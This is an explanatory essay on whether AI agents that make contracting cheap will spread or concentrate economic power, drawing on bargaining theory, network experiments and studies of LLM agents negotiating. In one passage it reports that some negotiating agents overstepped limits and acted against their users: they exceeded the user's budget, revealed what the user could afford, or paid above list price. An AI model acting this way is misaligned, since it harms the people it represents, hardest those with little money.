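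Platforms therefore have a reason to keep outside agents away, and some have started to do so with lawsuits, stricter terms of service and robots.txt files, which set rules for automated visitors. Platforms object, with some justification, that outside agents use data the platforms paid to collect and check. The agents' developers can reply that the platforms are protecting a monopoly. Some agents can get round the barriers by browsing as a person would, but platforms then look for ways to detect them.

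In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, Rothschild thinks this kind of imitation won't last. He expects consumers to have assistants that talk directly to businesses' agents. This could cut the cost of communicating almost to zero and remove much of the platforms' advantage. But platforms could preserve that advantage by letting agents communicate only within their own systems, which would keep leaving inconvenient. An open network would also need ways to establish the trust and safety that closed platforms already offer, which gives users a good reason to stay.

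In Rothschild's account, the companies that own the meeting places can deliberately keep the cost of a contract high, whereas the premise implies that technology sets that cost.

Some obstacles to contracting may also return because it has become too easy. When AI lets people apply for jobs with almost no effort, employers receive so many applications that they struggle to find the right person. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with fees, limits and identity checks. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge automated visitors.

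Even if AI agents can get past every platform, a few companies could end up supplying them. Training the large models behind agents has high fixed costs, and if successful agent providers turn out to need their own models, Shahidi and colleagues expect the agent business to become as concentrated as the model business already is. If three companies supplied everybody's agents, shoppers would depend on those companies for advice about marketplaces instead of depending on a marketplace.

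### When local knowledge can move to headquarters

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could not run an economy well, because the knowledge they would need is scattered among millions of people who can't pass it all on. A shopkeeper knows things that a distant executive doesn't, such as which customer always buys peppermint ice cream. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask how much of this argument still holds if AI can collect and use such knowledge.

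Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so whoever owns a café decides whatever the contract leaves open. Ownership also affects effort, because a manager will work harder at learning her neighbourhood's tastes if she would still benefit from that knowledge after falling out with headquarters.

The parties divide their earnings by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It gives each party the average of what she would add to the business if they all joined one at a time in random order. A given manager arrives last one time in three, and one time in six she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager. Half the time she arrives before headquarters, and then she has only what she owns, because the managers can work together only through headquarters.

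Let v be the value that a little more effort from her adds when she works with headquarters and one café. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which multiplies v by λ. If she owns her café, she loses that multiplier but can earn αv alone, where α lies between 0 and 1. What she adds when she arrives last is the same under both arrangements, so the comparison comes down to:

- headquarters owns the cafés: λv/6
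- the managers own them: v/6 + αv/2

Her incentive to make an effort is stronger under central ownership if λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters' incentive is at least as strong when it owns everything, so this condition is enough for central ownership to create more value in total. With α = 0.2, the condition holds if coordination raises the value of her effort by more than 60%.

Hayek's point applies if a café is useless without its manager's knowledge and she cannot pass that knowledge on. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning the second café when that café's manager is absent, so the benefit from λ disappears from the comparison. Taking away the manager's ownership weakens her incentive and does nothing for headquarters, so local ownership is better whatever the values of λ and α.

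AI could undo this by making the knowledge transferable. Software can already digitise old records, learn skilled workers' habits from transcripts of their work, and find patterns in sales data that nobody working there had noticed. Once headquarters can own the knowledge together with the café, central ownership is once again better if coordination is valuable enough.

Headquarters must also be able to digest what it knows. With N similar cafés, of which it can process only K at a time, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central ownership is better if:

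λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, if headquarters can process only 20 of them, this condition holds only when coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort about sixfold. If AI allows headquarters to process all 100, a gain of just over 20% is enough. These thresholds are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also be better below them.

In this model, the parties voluntarily choose their ownership arrangement together because it gives them more to share. A café owner who sells to the chain may do well from the sale. But she no longer has a café to fall back on, and the chain's software now incorporates her knowledge, so she will have less to bargain with when her next contract comes up. The model therefore describes how voluntary agreements can centralise control, which is a harder problem for the premise than a company that grows by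 force or fraud.

The model has clear limits as a forecast because it compares ways of dividing ownership within one business and does not determine how many rival chains will exist or how much power any of them will have over the public. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to the chapter, Goldfarb doubts that such a model supports broad conclusions about Hayek and planned economies.

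Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's historical cases at least show that headquarters can take over local decisions with technology much weaker than AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said that managers were there to carry out the plan, not to make it. Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock. The share of American retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017.

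It is unclear how much of that decline was due to computers, since large chains also benefited from buying in bulk. Retail is also a favourable case for the theory, because hundreds of similar shops can gain a lot from a common plan. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that these trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

### What could keep decisions local

Knowledge can also move from headquarters to local owners. Goldfarb observes that much of a franchise's know-how, such as marketing and managing supplies, is held at headquarters, while the local work is often already written down in a manual. With capable AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and plan her stock without joining a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen but still expect central control to prevail where the shops depend heavily on each other.

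Individuals may also need fewer colleagues. Goldfarb cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) in which people working alone with AI did as well as teams without it in an innovation challenge. This is evidence that some tasks may need fewer people, but it doesn't show whether those people will work for themselves, since a large company can give its employees the same tools.

His other example is the many small sellers who use Amazon's marketplace or Shopify, which provides software for online shops. They make their own business decisions while the platform handles payments and logistics. Whether this counts as decentralisation depends on whether one looks at the many sellers or the few platforms. Shopify is also among the companies that have limited what AI agents may do on merchants' sites.

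Goldfarb thinks his optimistic case depends on wide access to AI, and he notes that 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. Competition between several developers, and models that anyone can download and run, would make it harder for one company to set the terms. Wide use alone would not be enough, as Gmail shows.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give reasons to expect larger firms. The limits on company size have mostly been human: people communicate slowly, know more than they can put into words, and may shirk when nobody is watching. AI agents could share information almost instantly, and developers might train them not to shirk. A firm that uses many agents can also use data from their work to improve all of them at once, which would favour whichever firm is already largest.

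Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge or split their abilities. As the cost of holding many abilities in one firm falls, the economy can change suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones operating across many industries. Gradual change in the early years would therefore be poor evidence that the danger of concentration had passed. Hadfield and Koh add that a large firm need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers.

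Local control might survive for technical reasons. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention rare situations with little data, work that depends on touch or on reading a face, and decisions that can't wait for a signal to reach a distant computer. Contracts between machines will be incomplete too, so an agent on the spot may need authority to deal with surprises. They think local judgement is especially useful in turbulent times, but they expect better AI to shrink most of these exceptions.

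Laws could last longer, because they don't depend on AI remaining weak. Governments can block mergers, require platforms to work with competitors' products, let users take their data elsewhere, and require a licensed person to make certain decisions. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that the more concentrated an industry becomes, the more its leading firms can spend on lobbying against such rules. The rules are easier to pass while there are many firms of moderate size.

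### What figures on AI use can show

Large firms have been quicker to adopt AI. In Eurostat's 2025 survey of EU businesses with at least ten employees, more than half of large firms used AI, compared with about one in six small ones.

Most of this gap could arise because large firms have more departments, even if they have no advantage in using AI. Suppose every department in every firm has the same 5% chance of using AI. A firm with four departments then has about a 19% chance of using it somewhere, and a firm with fifteen has about a 54% chance. The larger firm is almost three times as likely to count as an adopter, although its departments are no more likely to use AI. A survey that asks only whether a firm uses AI also can't distinguish a firm that has replaced its regional managers with AI from one that uses it to summarise meetings.

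Simply combining several surveys doesn't give a clearer picture either. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) keeps figures from Eurostat, the OECD and the consultancy McKinsey separate because these organisations survey different populations and define AI use differently.

Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia dominates the AI chip market, which shows that the supply of the technology that makes contracting cheaper is highly concentrated. It doesn't show whether the number of firms buying that technology is rising or falling.

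Good evidence about the buyers will take years. The US Economic Census, which Autor and colleagues used, takes place every five years. The 2022 round covers a year in which ChatGPT was available for only a month, and the next covers 2027. Even then, sales figures won't show who makes the decisions inside a firm. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest checking directly whether firms that adopt AI later take decisions away from their local managers.

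## How voluntary trades divide the gains

The third premise is that voluntary trades spread gains widely enough that nobody's share of wealth keeps climbing. But a trade can benefit both sides and still widen the gap between them. If a landlord gains $900 from a lease and her tenant gains $100, both had good reason to sign, but she is $800 further ahead of him. How two parties divide the gains depends mostly on what each could get elsewhere, and AI agents could change those alternatives for better or worse.

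### What each side can fall back on

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash asked how two reasonable people would divide the gains from a deal. He listed conditions a fair-minded observer might accept, such as equal shares for two people in identical positions, and proved that only one rule meets them all. The rule picks the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, measured against what each would get without a deal.

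When the parties are dividing money, this means that each side gets its outside option plus half the surplus, which is whatever remains after covering both outside options. If M is the total and d₁ and d₂ are the outside options, the first party gets:

x₁ = d₁ + (M − d₁ − d₂)/2

Suppose a large buyer and a small supplier can make 100 together. The buyer could make 60 without the supplier, and the supplier has no other customer.

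| What changes | Outside options | Surplus | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 and 0 | 40 | 80/20 |
| The supplier finds another customer | 60 and 20 | 20 | 70/30 |
| The buyer finds a better alternative | 80 and 0 | 20 | 90/10 |
| Both options improve by 10 | 70 and 10 | 20 | 80/20 |

An AI agent that finds the supplier a second customer therefore earns her 10 even if she never sells to that customer. But the buyer's agent can search too. If easier search improves both sides' options equally, the split does not change, so AI agents will empower weaker parties only if they improve those parties' options more.

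In every row, the gap between the two shares equals the gap between the outside options, so a deal under Nash's rule preserves the existing gap. If talks fail in the first row, each side loses 20. That is a quarter of the buyer's income from the deal but all of the supplier's, so a threat to walk away frightens the supplier much more than it frightens the buyer.

The gap does widen if one side takes more than half the surplus. If the buyer takes three quarters of it, the split becomes 90/10. One side might take more because it is more patient. Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) analyses two people who take turns making offers, where each rejection delays the deal. Suppose a round of delay reduces the value of the deal by 10% for an employer and by 20% for a worker who is behind on his rent. The employer then gets 71% of the gains if she makes the first offer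 and 64% if the worker does. Poverty can thus weaken a bargainer's position both by leaving him with worse alternatives and by making it harder for him to wait.

### Positions in a network

A party's outside option depends on who else will deal with it, and on who else those people can deal with. The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that Ann's power over Ben equals Ben's dependence on Ann. He depends on her more if he badly wants what she offers, and less if he can get it from someone else.

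Karen Cook and Emerson tested this idea in *Power, Equity and Commitment in Exchange Networks* (1978). They had volunteers bargain from separate rooms over points worth money, and gave some volunteers better alternative partners than others had. The people with better alternatives earned more, even though they didn't know their position was special. Cook and Emerson also found that once people knew how unequal the profits were, concern for fairness could keep them from pressing their advantage.

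In a common version of these experiments, two linked people share 24 points if they agree on a split and get nothing if they don't. Each person can make only one deal per round. When Ann, Ben and Carla form a line with Ben in the middle, at least one of Ann and Carla gets nothing each round, so they compete by offering Ben a larger share. David Easley and Jon Kleinberg report in *Networks, Crowds, and Markets* (2010) that the middle person took about five sixths of the money, or 20 of 24 points, in one set of experiments.

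Adding Dev to the end of the line weakens Ben. He can still threaten to leave Ann for Carla, but Carla now has Dev, so Ben would have to match what she gets from him. Let x be the points that Ben gets from Ann. By symmetry, Carla gets x from Dev, so luring her away would leave Ben with 24 − x. That is his outside option, and Ann's is zero. Nash's rule gives:

x = (24 − x) + x/2

The solution is x = 16, which leaves Ann with 8. In the experiments that Easley and Kleinberg describe, people in Ben's position got between 14 and 16.

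In *The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks* (1983), Cook, Emerson and two colleagues studied a network whose main links formed a line of five people. The people on either side of the centre did best, because each had a partner at the end of the line who could trade with nobody else and would accept poor terms. The person in the centre did less well because both of her partners could turn to someone more desperate.

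The number of contracts people sign is therefore a poor guide to who holds power. In the line of three, a new link between Ann and Carla would end Ben's advantage because they could trade without him. A new link between Ben and another isolated person would give him one more bidder. AI agents could create many links of both kinds. The dispute over outside agents on shopping platforms shows that people in the middle have a reason to block links that let others trade without them.

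The experiments exaggerate the effect in one way by allowing only one deal per round, which puts participants at constant risk of being left out. A company that sells software can serve every customer, so its customers don't have to outbid each other to get a deal.

### Fair bets that end with one owner

Even when people have equal outside options, wealth may still concentrate through luck. Anirban Chakraborti described a simple model of this in 2002, and the science writer Brian Hayes named it the yard-sale model. It assumes that people often misjudge what things are worth. When someone pays too much for a used car, for example, a little wealth passes to the seller. The model treats each trade as a fair coin flip for a fraction of the poorer party's wealth, since nobody can lose more than they have.

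Suppose two people start with 100 each and always bet 20% of the poorer one's wealth. The first bet is for 20 and leaves them with 80 and 120. The next is for 16, because the loser now has less. If he wins it, he has 96 and the other person has 104, so he is behind even though each has won once.

While he is the poorer of the two, a win multiplies his wealth by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8, so one of each leaves him with 96% of what he had. After 50 wins and 50 losses, he would have about 13%. His expected wealth doesn't fall, because each bet is fair, but that average includes rare long winning streaks that offset the typical decline.

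The process almost certainly ends with one person owning practically everything. Each person's wealth must stay between 0 and 200 and has no tendency to rise or fall, so it must eventually settle near a fixed value. It can't settle while the bets are still large, and the bets become negligible only when one person has next to nothing. The same happens with ten people or ten million. A society that starts with ten equal members ends with an effective number of actors of one, even though nobody cheated and every bet was voluntary.

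People usually trade because each values what the other has, but the model leaves out this gain and treats trades as bets that create no surplus. Suppose each deal also gives both sides a sure gain worth 2% of the poorer party's wealth. A win then multiplies his wealth by 1.22 and a loss by 0.82. The product of the two is slightly more than 1, so his wealth no longer tends to shrink. The richer person gets the same sum, which is a smaller fraction of her wealth. A modest surplus, shared equally, is therefore enough to offset quite large bets.

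The yard-sale model does not describe buying bread well, because the shopper's gain is large compared with any error in the price. It fits houses, shares and small businesses better, because people trade them rarely, stake much of their wealth on them and often misjudge their value. The model also assumes that people keep accepting bets that a cautious person would refuse, which is plausible only if they don't realise they are betting.

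The mathematician Bruce Boghosian and his colleagues added redistribution to the model. After each round, everyone pays the same small percentage of their wealth into a pot, which the government divides equally, so wealth moves from people above the average to people below it. With a fair coin, any tax rate above zero prevents one person from ending up with everything.

In *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (2017), they also biased the coin in favour of the richer party, who may get cheaper loans or better advice. If the bias is weaker than the redistribution, wealth stays spread out. If it is stronger, one owner ends up with a fixed share of the total:

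oligarch's share = 1 − χ/ζ

Here χ is the strength of the redistribution and ζ the strength of the bias. When the bias is twice as strong as the redistribution, a single owner holds half of everything. The change is abrupt in that there is no oligarch below the threshold, so a society could see its richest members' advantages grow for years with little warning that an oligarch could emerge.

Boghosian reported in *Is Inequality Inevitable?* (2019) that an extended version of the model closely matches the distribution of wealth in the United States. The match is limited evidence for the model, because a model with several adjustable numbers can fit a curve even if its mechanism is wrong. Fortunes could equally diverge because rich people earn higher returns on their savings. Still, the model gives a reason to care about small, repeated advantages in bargaining, which experiments with AI agents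 have started to find.

### AI agents of unequal skill

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had language models haggle over real products, from electronics to cars and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. As a baseline, DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, played both sides. Zhu and colleagues then replaced it on one side with one of three weaker models. Weaker buyers paid roughly 2% more. Weaker sellers earned 9.5% less on average, and the weakest earned 14% less. These figures compare sale prices, so merchants with thin margins would lose a much larger share of their profit.

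Some agents also ignored their instructions. The smallest model in the main comparison exceeded its user's budget in almost 12% of cases. The problem was worst when the budget was low, so it would hurt people with little money the most. Other buying agents told the seller how much they could afford and then paid more than the list price.

No people took part in those sales. *Project Deal* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes an experiment in December 2025 in which 69 of the company's employees let agents trade their actual belongings. Each employee had $100 to spend and told an AI interviewer what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then bargained without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000, determined who got what. In two of the other runs, a coin toss decided whether each person's agent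 was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

People represented by Opus, the stronger agent, completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus sold it.

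The people who got worse deals didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the fairness of their deals at an average of 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that chance could easily explain. With so few people, the survey could have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction, but it suggests that people can't be relied on to spot a 12% disadvantage, even when they see the results side by side.

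Two things naturally limit unequal bargaining, and both require people to know about it. A customer who realises that her agent is losing her money can switch to another, and an advantaged party who sees the inequality may hold back, as some of Cook and Emerson's volunteers did. If nobody notices, small losses can keep accumulating and may eventually concentrate wealth in a few hands, as happens in the yard-sale model.

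But a more capable model doesn't always get a larger share of the gains. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained with a seller who didn't. Among models from the same company, the stronger one tended to get more. For example, the buyer's share of the gains fell from 37.9% to 35.2% when GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2. Capability was a poor guide when comparing models from different companies. Alibaba's best model was highly capable but kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models.

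The biggest influence on the split was how patient the instructions told each agent to be, which accounted for 90% of the variation the experiment could explain. Anyone can tell an agent to be patient for free, but this may help people who can't afford the best model less than the experiments suggest, because the prompts told each agent how patient the other was. A real employer may not believe an agent that claims to be in no hurry when the worker it represents needs money for rent.

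In Project Deal, by contrast, employees who asked their agents to bargain aggressively did no better than those who asked them to be nice. Anthropic notes that this is somewhat in tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affected the results. Telling an agent to be tough may be less useful than telling it exactly what a delay is worth.

Some models barely respond to bargaining power. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) describes a simulated house sale in which the buyer was sometimes desperate, with young children, a cramped flat and no other house lined up. GPT-4o-mini settled on about $225,000 whether its side was strong or weak. An agent like that would keep a desperate buyer from paying more because she was desperate. But it would also fail to get a better price for someone in a strong position, so people with good alternatives would have reason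 to use a different agent.

### Publicly funded agents

Krier wants AI agents to settle many disputes by bargaining, but he accepts that unequal access to them could be a problem at first. He proposes that governments or charities pay for a basic agent for people who can't afford one, much as public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer. The funding could come as "agent vouchers", modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, which let families choose a school at public expense. He would make the vouchers generous for healthcare, education and democratic decisions, but not for quarrels over parking or lawn ornaments. Another option is to give everyone the same allowance of computing power to use as they like, so officials wouldn't have to decide which needs are essential.

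Krier expects the cost to fall towards zero as the technology spreads, and he points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison is not quite right because, unlike a phone, an agent competes with the one on the other side, so its value depends on how good that other agent is. A reader who commented on Krier's essay at its publisher, the Cosmos Institute, added that AI agents may differ in intelligence far more than people do.

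Liang and Xu's results partly support both sides. With the weakest models they tested, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that left one party with a loss, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the best. A public programme that paid for a mid-range agent could therefore prevent most of these loss-making contracts. It might not close the remaining gap in price, which is harder to see and lasts as long as richer people can buy a better agent.

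*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions a different remedy, in which agents carry credentials and deal only with agents of similar ability. This would stop strong agents from taking advantage of weak ones. It could also shut people with weak agents out of deals with large companies, leaving them with fewer alternatives. The paper says an easy solution is unlikely, and adds that existing inequalities may be no less troubling. For example, a tenant who now faces her landlord's lawyer alone would probably be better off with a mediocre agent than with none.

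Vouchers also don't change outside options. In the earlier example, the large buyer gets 90 and the small supplier gets 10 if the buyer's agent wins three quarters of the surplus. An equally good agent for the supplier brings the split back to 80/20. To get to 70/30, she needs a better outside option, such as a second customer or savings that let her turn the deal down. Krier also recognises this problem, giving the example of a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute for very little because he needs cash at once. Even the best agent could advise him to sell.

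Krier leaves the starting distribution of rights to law and democratic politics. If voluntary trade spreads gains widely only after politics has given people something to fall back on, the premise depends on a government able and willing to provide it. In Boghosian's model, too, a government has to collect the tax that keeps wealth dispersed.

### Would powerful AI systems trade with people at all?

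*Gaming the Future* argues that people and AI systems could keep trading even if AI systems outdid people at everything. It relies on the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. According to this principle, a party that is better at every job still gains by concentrating on the jobs where its lead is largest and buying the rest.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. To cook a meal, the AI system gives up five reports and the person gives up half a report. If they trade one meal for one report, the AI system gives up only one report for each meal instead of five, and the person gets two reports for an hour's work instead of one.

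A common objection uses the example of orangutans. They are specialised in things that humans aren't good at, yet they play almost no part in the human economy, and people have cleared much of their forest. An orangutan would presumably do some useful task in exchange for fruit, but hardly anyone offers, because finding the task, explaining it and checking the result would take more effort than the work is worth.

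Comparative advantage by itself doesn't rule this out. Cooking a meal takes the AI system three minutes, and writing a report to trade for one takes 36 seconds, so it saves 2.4 minutes by buying. If dealing with the person takes longer than that, it will cook for itself. Contracts that take less time to arrange help, which is one of the better arguments for them. But if the AI system becomes ten times faster at both jobs, the saving shrinks to about 14 seconds, and the person doesn't respond any faster.

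People may also trade with AI systems and still earn too little to live on. The AI system will never give more than five reports for a meal, so an hour of the person's work can't earn more than ten. That may not cover an hour's food and rent. If AI systems can use land and electricity more productively than people can, they will bid up the price of both. Farm horses could still do useful work after tractors arrived, but in most cases the work was no longer worth the cost of feed.

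*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a starker result with a mathematical model. Each participant, human or AI, divides its money in fixed proportions between its own products and those of other participants. It keeps the money it spends on its own products and gets the rest back only if others buy from it. The total amount of money is fixed, and each dollar a given buyer spends with a given seller brings that buyer the same benefit.

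With two participants, Anna and an AI system, suppose a dollar brings Anna a benefit of a when she spends it on herself and b when she spends it on the AI system. If she spends a share p of her money on the AI system and it spends a share q of its money on her, she ends up holding q/(p + q) of all the money. Her long-run benefit is:

V = q[pb + (1 − p)a]/(p + q)

Spending more on the AI system raises V only if q(b − a) > a. Since q can't be larger than 1, b has to be more than twice a. If both sides spend everything on each other, each holds half the money, so what they buy has to be at least twice as good to make up for it. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own spending. Trade happens in equilibrium only if it at least doubles the benefit per dollar for both sides, and even then, not trading is also an equilibrium.

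Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AI systems and two less capable humans, and assume that any buyer gets more per dollar from either AI system than from either human. An AI system would therefore do better to spend money on itself than to buy from a human. Since the humans earn nothing from the AI systems, they would run out of money if they kept buying from them. In every equilibrium, each group trades only within itself.

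This result doesn't refute Ricardo's argument, which relies on specialisation and flexible prices. Here each participant sells one product, so nobody can specialise, and the benefit per dollar is fixed, so the humans can't win customers by cutting their prices. In a market with flexible prices, a cook who is slower than the AI system can compete by charging less. The result is more relevant where people can't cut their prices enough to compete, for example because they have to earn enough to eat.

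Another of their examples supports a more hopeful strategy. A participant gets 9.8 units of benefit per dollar from one supplier and only one unit from another, but she does best by spending everything with the second, because it spends half of its money with her. People who would lose customers to AI systems might likewise do better by buying from each other, although each would have to turn down a better offer.

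People left out of trade can still keep what they own. In the model, the humans whom the AI systems ignore keep their money and their own small economy. Orangutans lost their forest because they had no rights that people had to respect. They would be far safer with an enforceable claim to it, even if nobody ever traded with them. *Gaming the Future* similarly blames the mistreatment of animals on the lack of voluntary rules between species, and expresses the hope that people can set such boundaries for AI systems while they are still building them. People would then depend on the boundaries for protection. But if powerful AI systems or their owners decided to ignore the boundaries, people whom the systems don't need as trading partners would have nothing to withhold in response.

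## Coalitions of the many and of the few

The fourth premise is that easier coordination lets the many resist the few. People who have little to bargain with on their own can sometimes get what they want by acting together, as strikers and boycotters do. Large groups have always found this harder than small ones, so they seem to have the most to gain if AI agents make it easier. But members of small groups often don't trust each other, and AI could ease that problem too.

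### Why small groups organise first

The economist Mancur Olson explained the disadvantage of large groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a tariff on imported sugar costs each of 50 million households $4 a year and earns each of five sugar producers an extra $30 million. Together, the households lose $200 million, more than the $150 million the producers gain. But hardly anyone will spend an evening campaigning to save $4, especially since they would get the cheaper sugar anyway if other people did the work. One producer could pay for a $10 million lobbying campaign alone and still come out $20 million ahead.

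Large groups are hard to organise, and their members are tempted to free-ride, which means enjoying a benefit without contributing to it. Olson thought these groups usually had to either compel people to contribute or offer rewards that only members receive. A trade union, for example, might offer its members insurance, because workers would get the pay rise it negotiates whether or not they joined.

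Holcombe (2018), in *The Coase Theorem, Applied to Markets and Government*, argues that in politics "transaction costs separate the elite from the masses." The US Congress has 535 members, few enough to know each other and trade favours. Lobbyists can join these negotiations by offering campaign contributions or jobs for lawmakers' relatives. Millions of other people have no practical way to take part, so they have to live with the resulting policies. Holcombe adds that someone left out of one market deal may well take part in the next, whereas political insiders tend to remain insiders.

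If transaction costs are what separates the two groups, lowering them should help the outsiders most. Suppose it costs $5 to contact a household and sign it up for a campaign against the sugar tariff. Organising all 50 million households would cost $250 million, more than the tariff itself costs. If AI agents can do the same for 5 cents per household, the total falls to $2.5 million. The five producers save almost nothing, because so small a group could already organise easily. This is a good argument for the premise, but it deals only with the cost of organising, and each household would still prefer the others to pay the 5 cents.

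### Ten thousand residents and a factory

Krier imagines a factory that wants to increase its emissions. The AI agents of 10,000 local residents form a coalition "in a nanosecond" and name a single price for accepting the pollution. He compares the coalition to a trade union that can stand up to concentrated wealth.

Krier proposes a bargaining club to deal with residents who might hold out for an absurd sum. In his example, homeowners object to a new building. Each privately states the least she would accept, and software combines the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that nobody gains by exaggerating because everyone receives the same price, which is true as long as no one person's answer sets that price. But if the developer needs everybody's consent, the price has to satisfy whoever asks for the most, and that person can raise it by asking for more. Krier also proposes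 taxing people on the value they claim, which makes an inflated claim expensive.

The residents can charge the factory for polluting only if it needs their permission. If the law lets it pollute, they have to pay it to stop, and free-riding becomes a problem. Suppose each of 10,000 residents values cleaner air at $200, for a total of $2 million, and the factory would stop for $1 million. If everyone contributes, each pays $100 and is $100 better off. But a resident who expects 6,000 others to join would pay about $167 for cleaner air she could have for free. She does better by staying out, as does anyone else with the same expectation.

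A member has a selfish reason to stay only if the deal would collapse without her. With equal shares, that is the case when the coalition has 5,001 members, the fewest who would find the payment worthwhile. Each then pays $199.96, for a net gain of 4 cents. If taking part costs her 5 cents in computing fees, she is better off leaving.

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, examined this kind of problem more generally. The Coase theorem is the idea that if bargaining costs nothing, people will reach every agreement that would benefit them all. They pointed out that if bargaining is voluntary, people first decide whether to take part, and only those who do can make a deal. In their model, the results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs undermine the efficient outcome. They suggested a form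 of coercion as a remedy. AI agents that make bargaining nearly free may therefore not be enough, and the remedy goes beyond the voluntary dealings the premise relies on.

The number of parties also matters. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen found that in their model, two parties who are free to make contracts reach an efficient outcome even if either may refuse to negotiate. With more than two parties, voluntary participation can make every plausible outcome inefficient. Two companies planning a deal at the public's expense would thus avoid the participation problem that members of the public face when they try to respond together.

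Better contracts can reduce free-riding. Under an assurance contract, familiar from crowdfunding, nobody pays unless enough people sign. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a stronger version, the dominant assurance contract. If too few people sign, the organiser pays a small bonus to those who did. Suppose the contract requires all 10,000 residents to sign. Nobody can free-ride, because one refusal would stop the deal, and anyone who expects it to fail should sign to collect the bonus.

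But if each resident has even a one in a thousand chance of refusing, out of spite or because her agent is offline, the chance that all 10,000 sign is less than 1 in 20,000. If five companies each have the same chance of refusing, the chance that all five sign is 99.5%. The organiser could require only 9,900 signatures, but then a resident who expects plenty of others to sign can safely stay out.

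### What large groups have managed

Many real groups do better than this reasoning implies. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that shared a resource their members could easily overuse, such as alpine meadows in Switzerland, forests in Japan and irrigation canals in Spain and the Philippines. Each resource she studied served 50 to 15,000 people. Farmers near Valencia have governed their canals for more than five centuries, and a tribunal they elect still meets outside the city's cathedral on Thursdays to settle disputes over water.

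Ostrom identified eight conditions that long-lasting systems for managing a shared resource tended to meet. They had clear limits on who could use the resource, and their rules suited local conditions. Most users could take part in changing those rules. Monitors answered to the users, and penalties started small and rose for repeat offenders. Members had a cheap way to settle disputes, and the government accepted their right to organise. Large systems consisted of small groups within larger ones. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found these conditions well supported overall.

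AI agents could make several of the conditions easier to meet by measuring water use, hearing minor disputes and collecting everyone's views on a new rule. Some of Ostrom's communities had already made monitoring very easy. Where farmers take water in turn, for example, the next farmer in line is waiting there and will notice if her neighbour takes too long.

Nesting could also help with free-riding. If the 10,000 residents form 200 blocks of 50, each block can take responsibility for its own share of the payment. A resident who refuses to contribute then faces 49 neighbours who know about it and may need to borrow her ladder or want her support next month. A coalition that agents assemble instantly from strangers would lack these relationships.

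Other conditions depend on people outside the group. Agents can't make a hostile government respect a community's right to organise, and a ruler who fears large coalitions has a reason to ban them. Clear boundaries can also exclude people who need the resource. A fishing village that keeps out newcomers protects the fish, but also the incomes of the families already there. Ostrom's evidence shows that thousands of people can cooperate for generations without an owner or ministry in charge. It is weaker evidence that they can defeat a powerful opponent, since most of the communities she studied were managing their own members.

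### What AI tools could do for small groups

Five sugar producers don't need help finding each other, but if they form a cartel, each will worry that another is secretly undercutting the agreed price. Officers planning a coup worry that one of them will report the plot. Groups like these would gain little from easier contact, but could gain a great deal from being able to trust each other more easily.

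Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes tools of both kinds. It is part of a series, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), on how near-term AI could help people reason and cooperate. One proposed tool would interview up to 300 people separately and suggest decisions they could all accept. Others would negotiate deals, judge contract disputes or introduce people with compatible aims. AI systems could also check an institution's public claims against its internal records without exposing those records. Forethought mentions the British Post Office scandal over the Horizon computer system, in which better oversight might have prevented hundreds of wrongful prosecutions.

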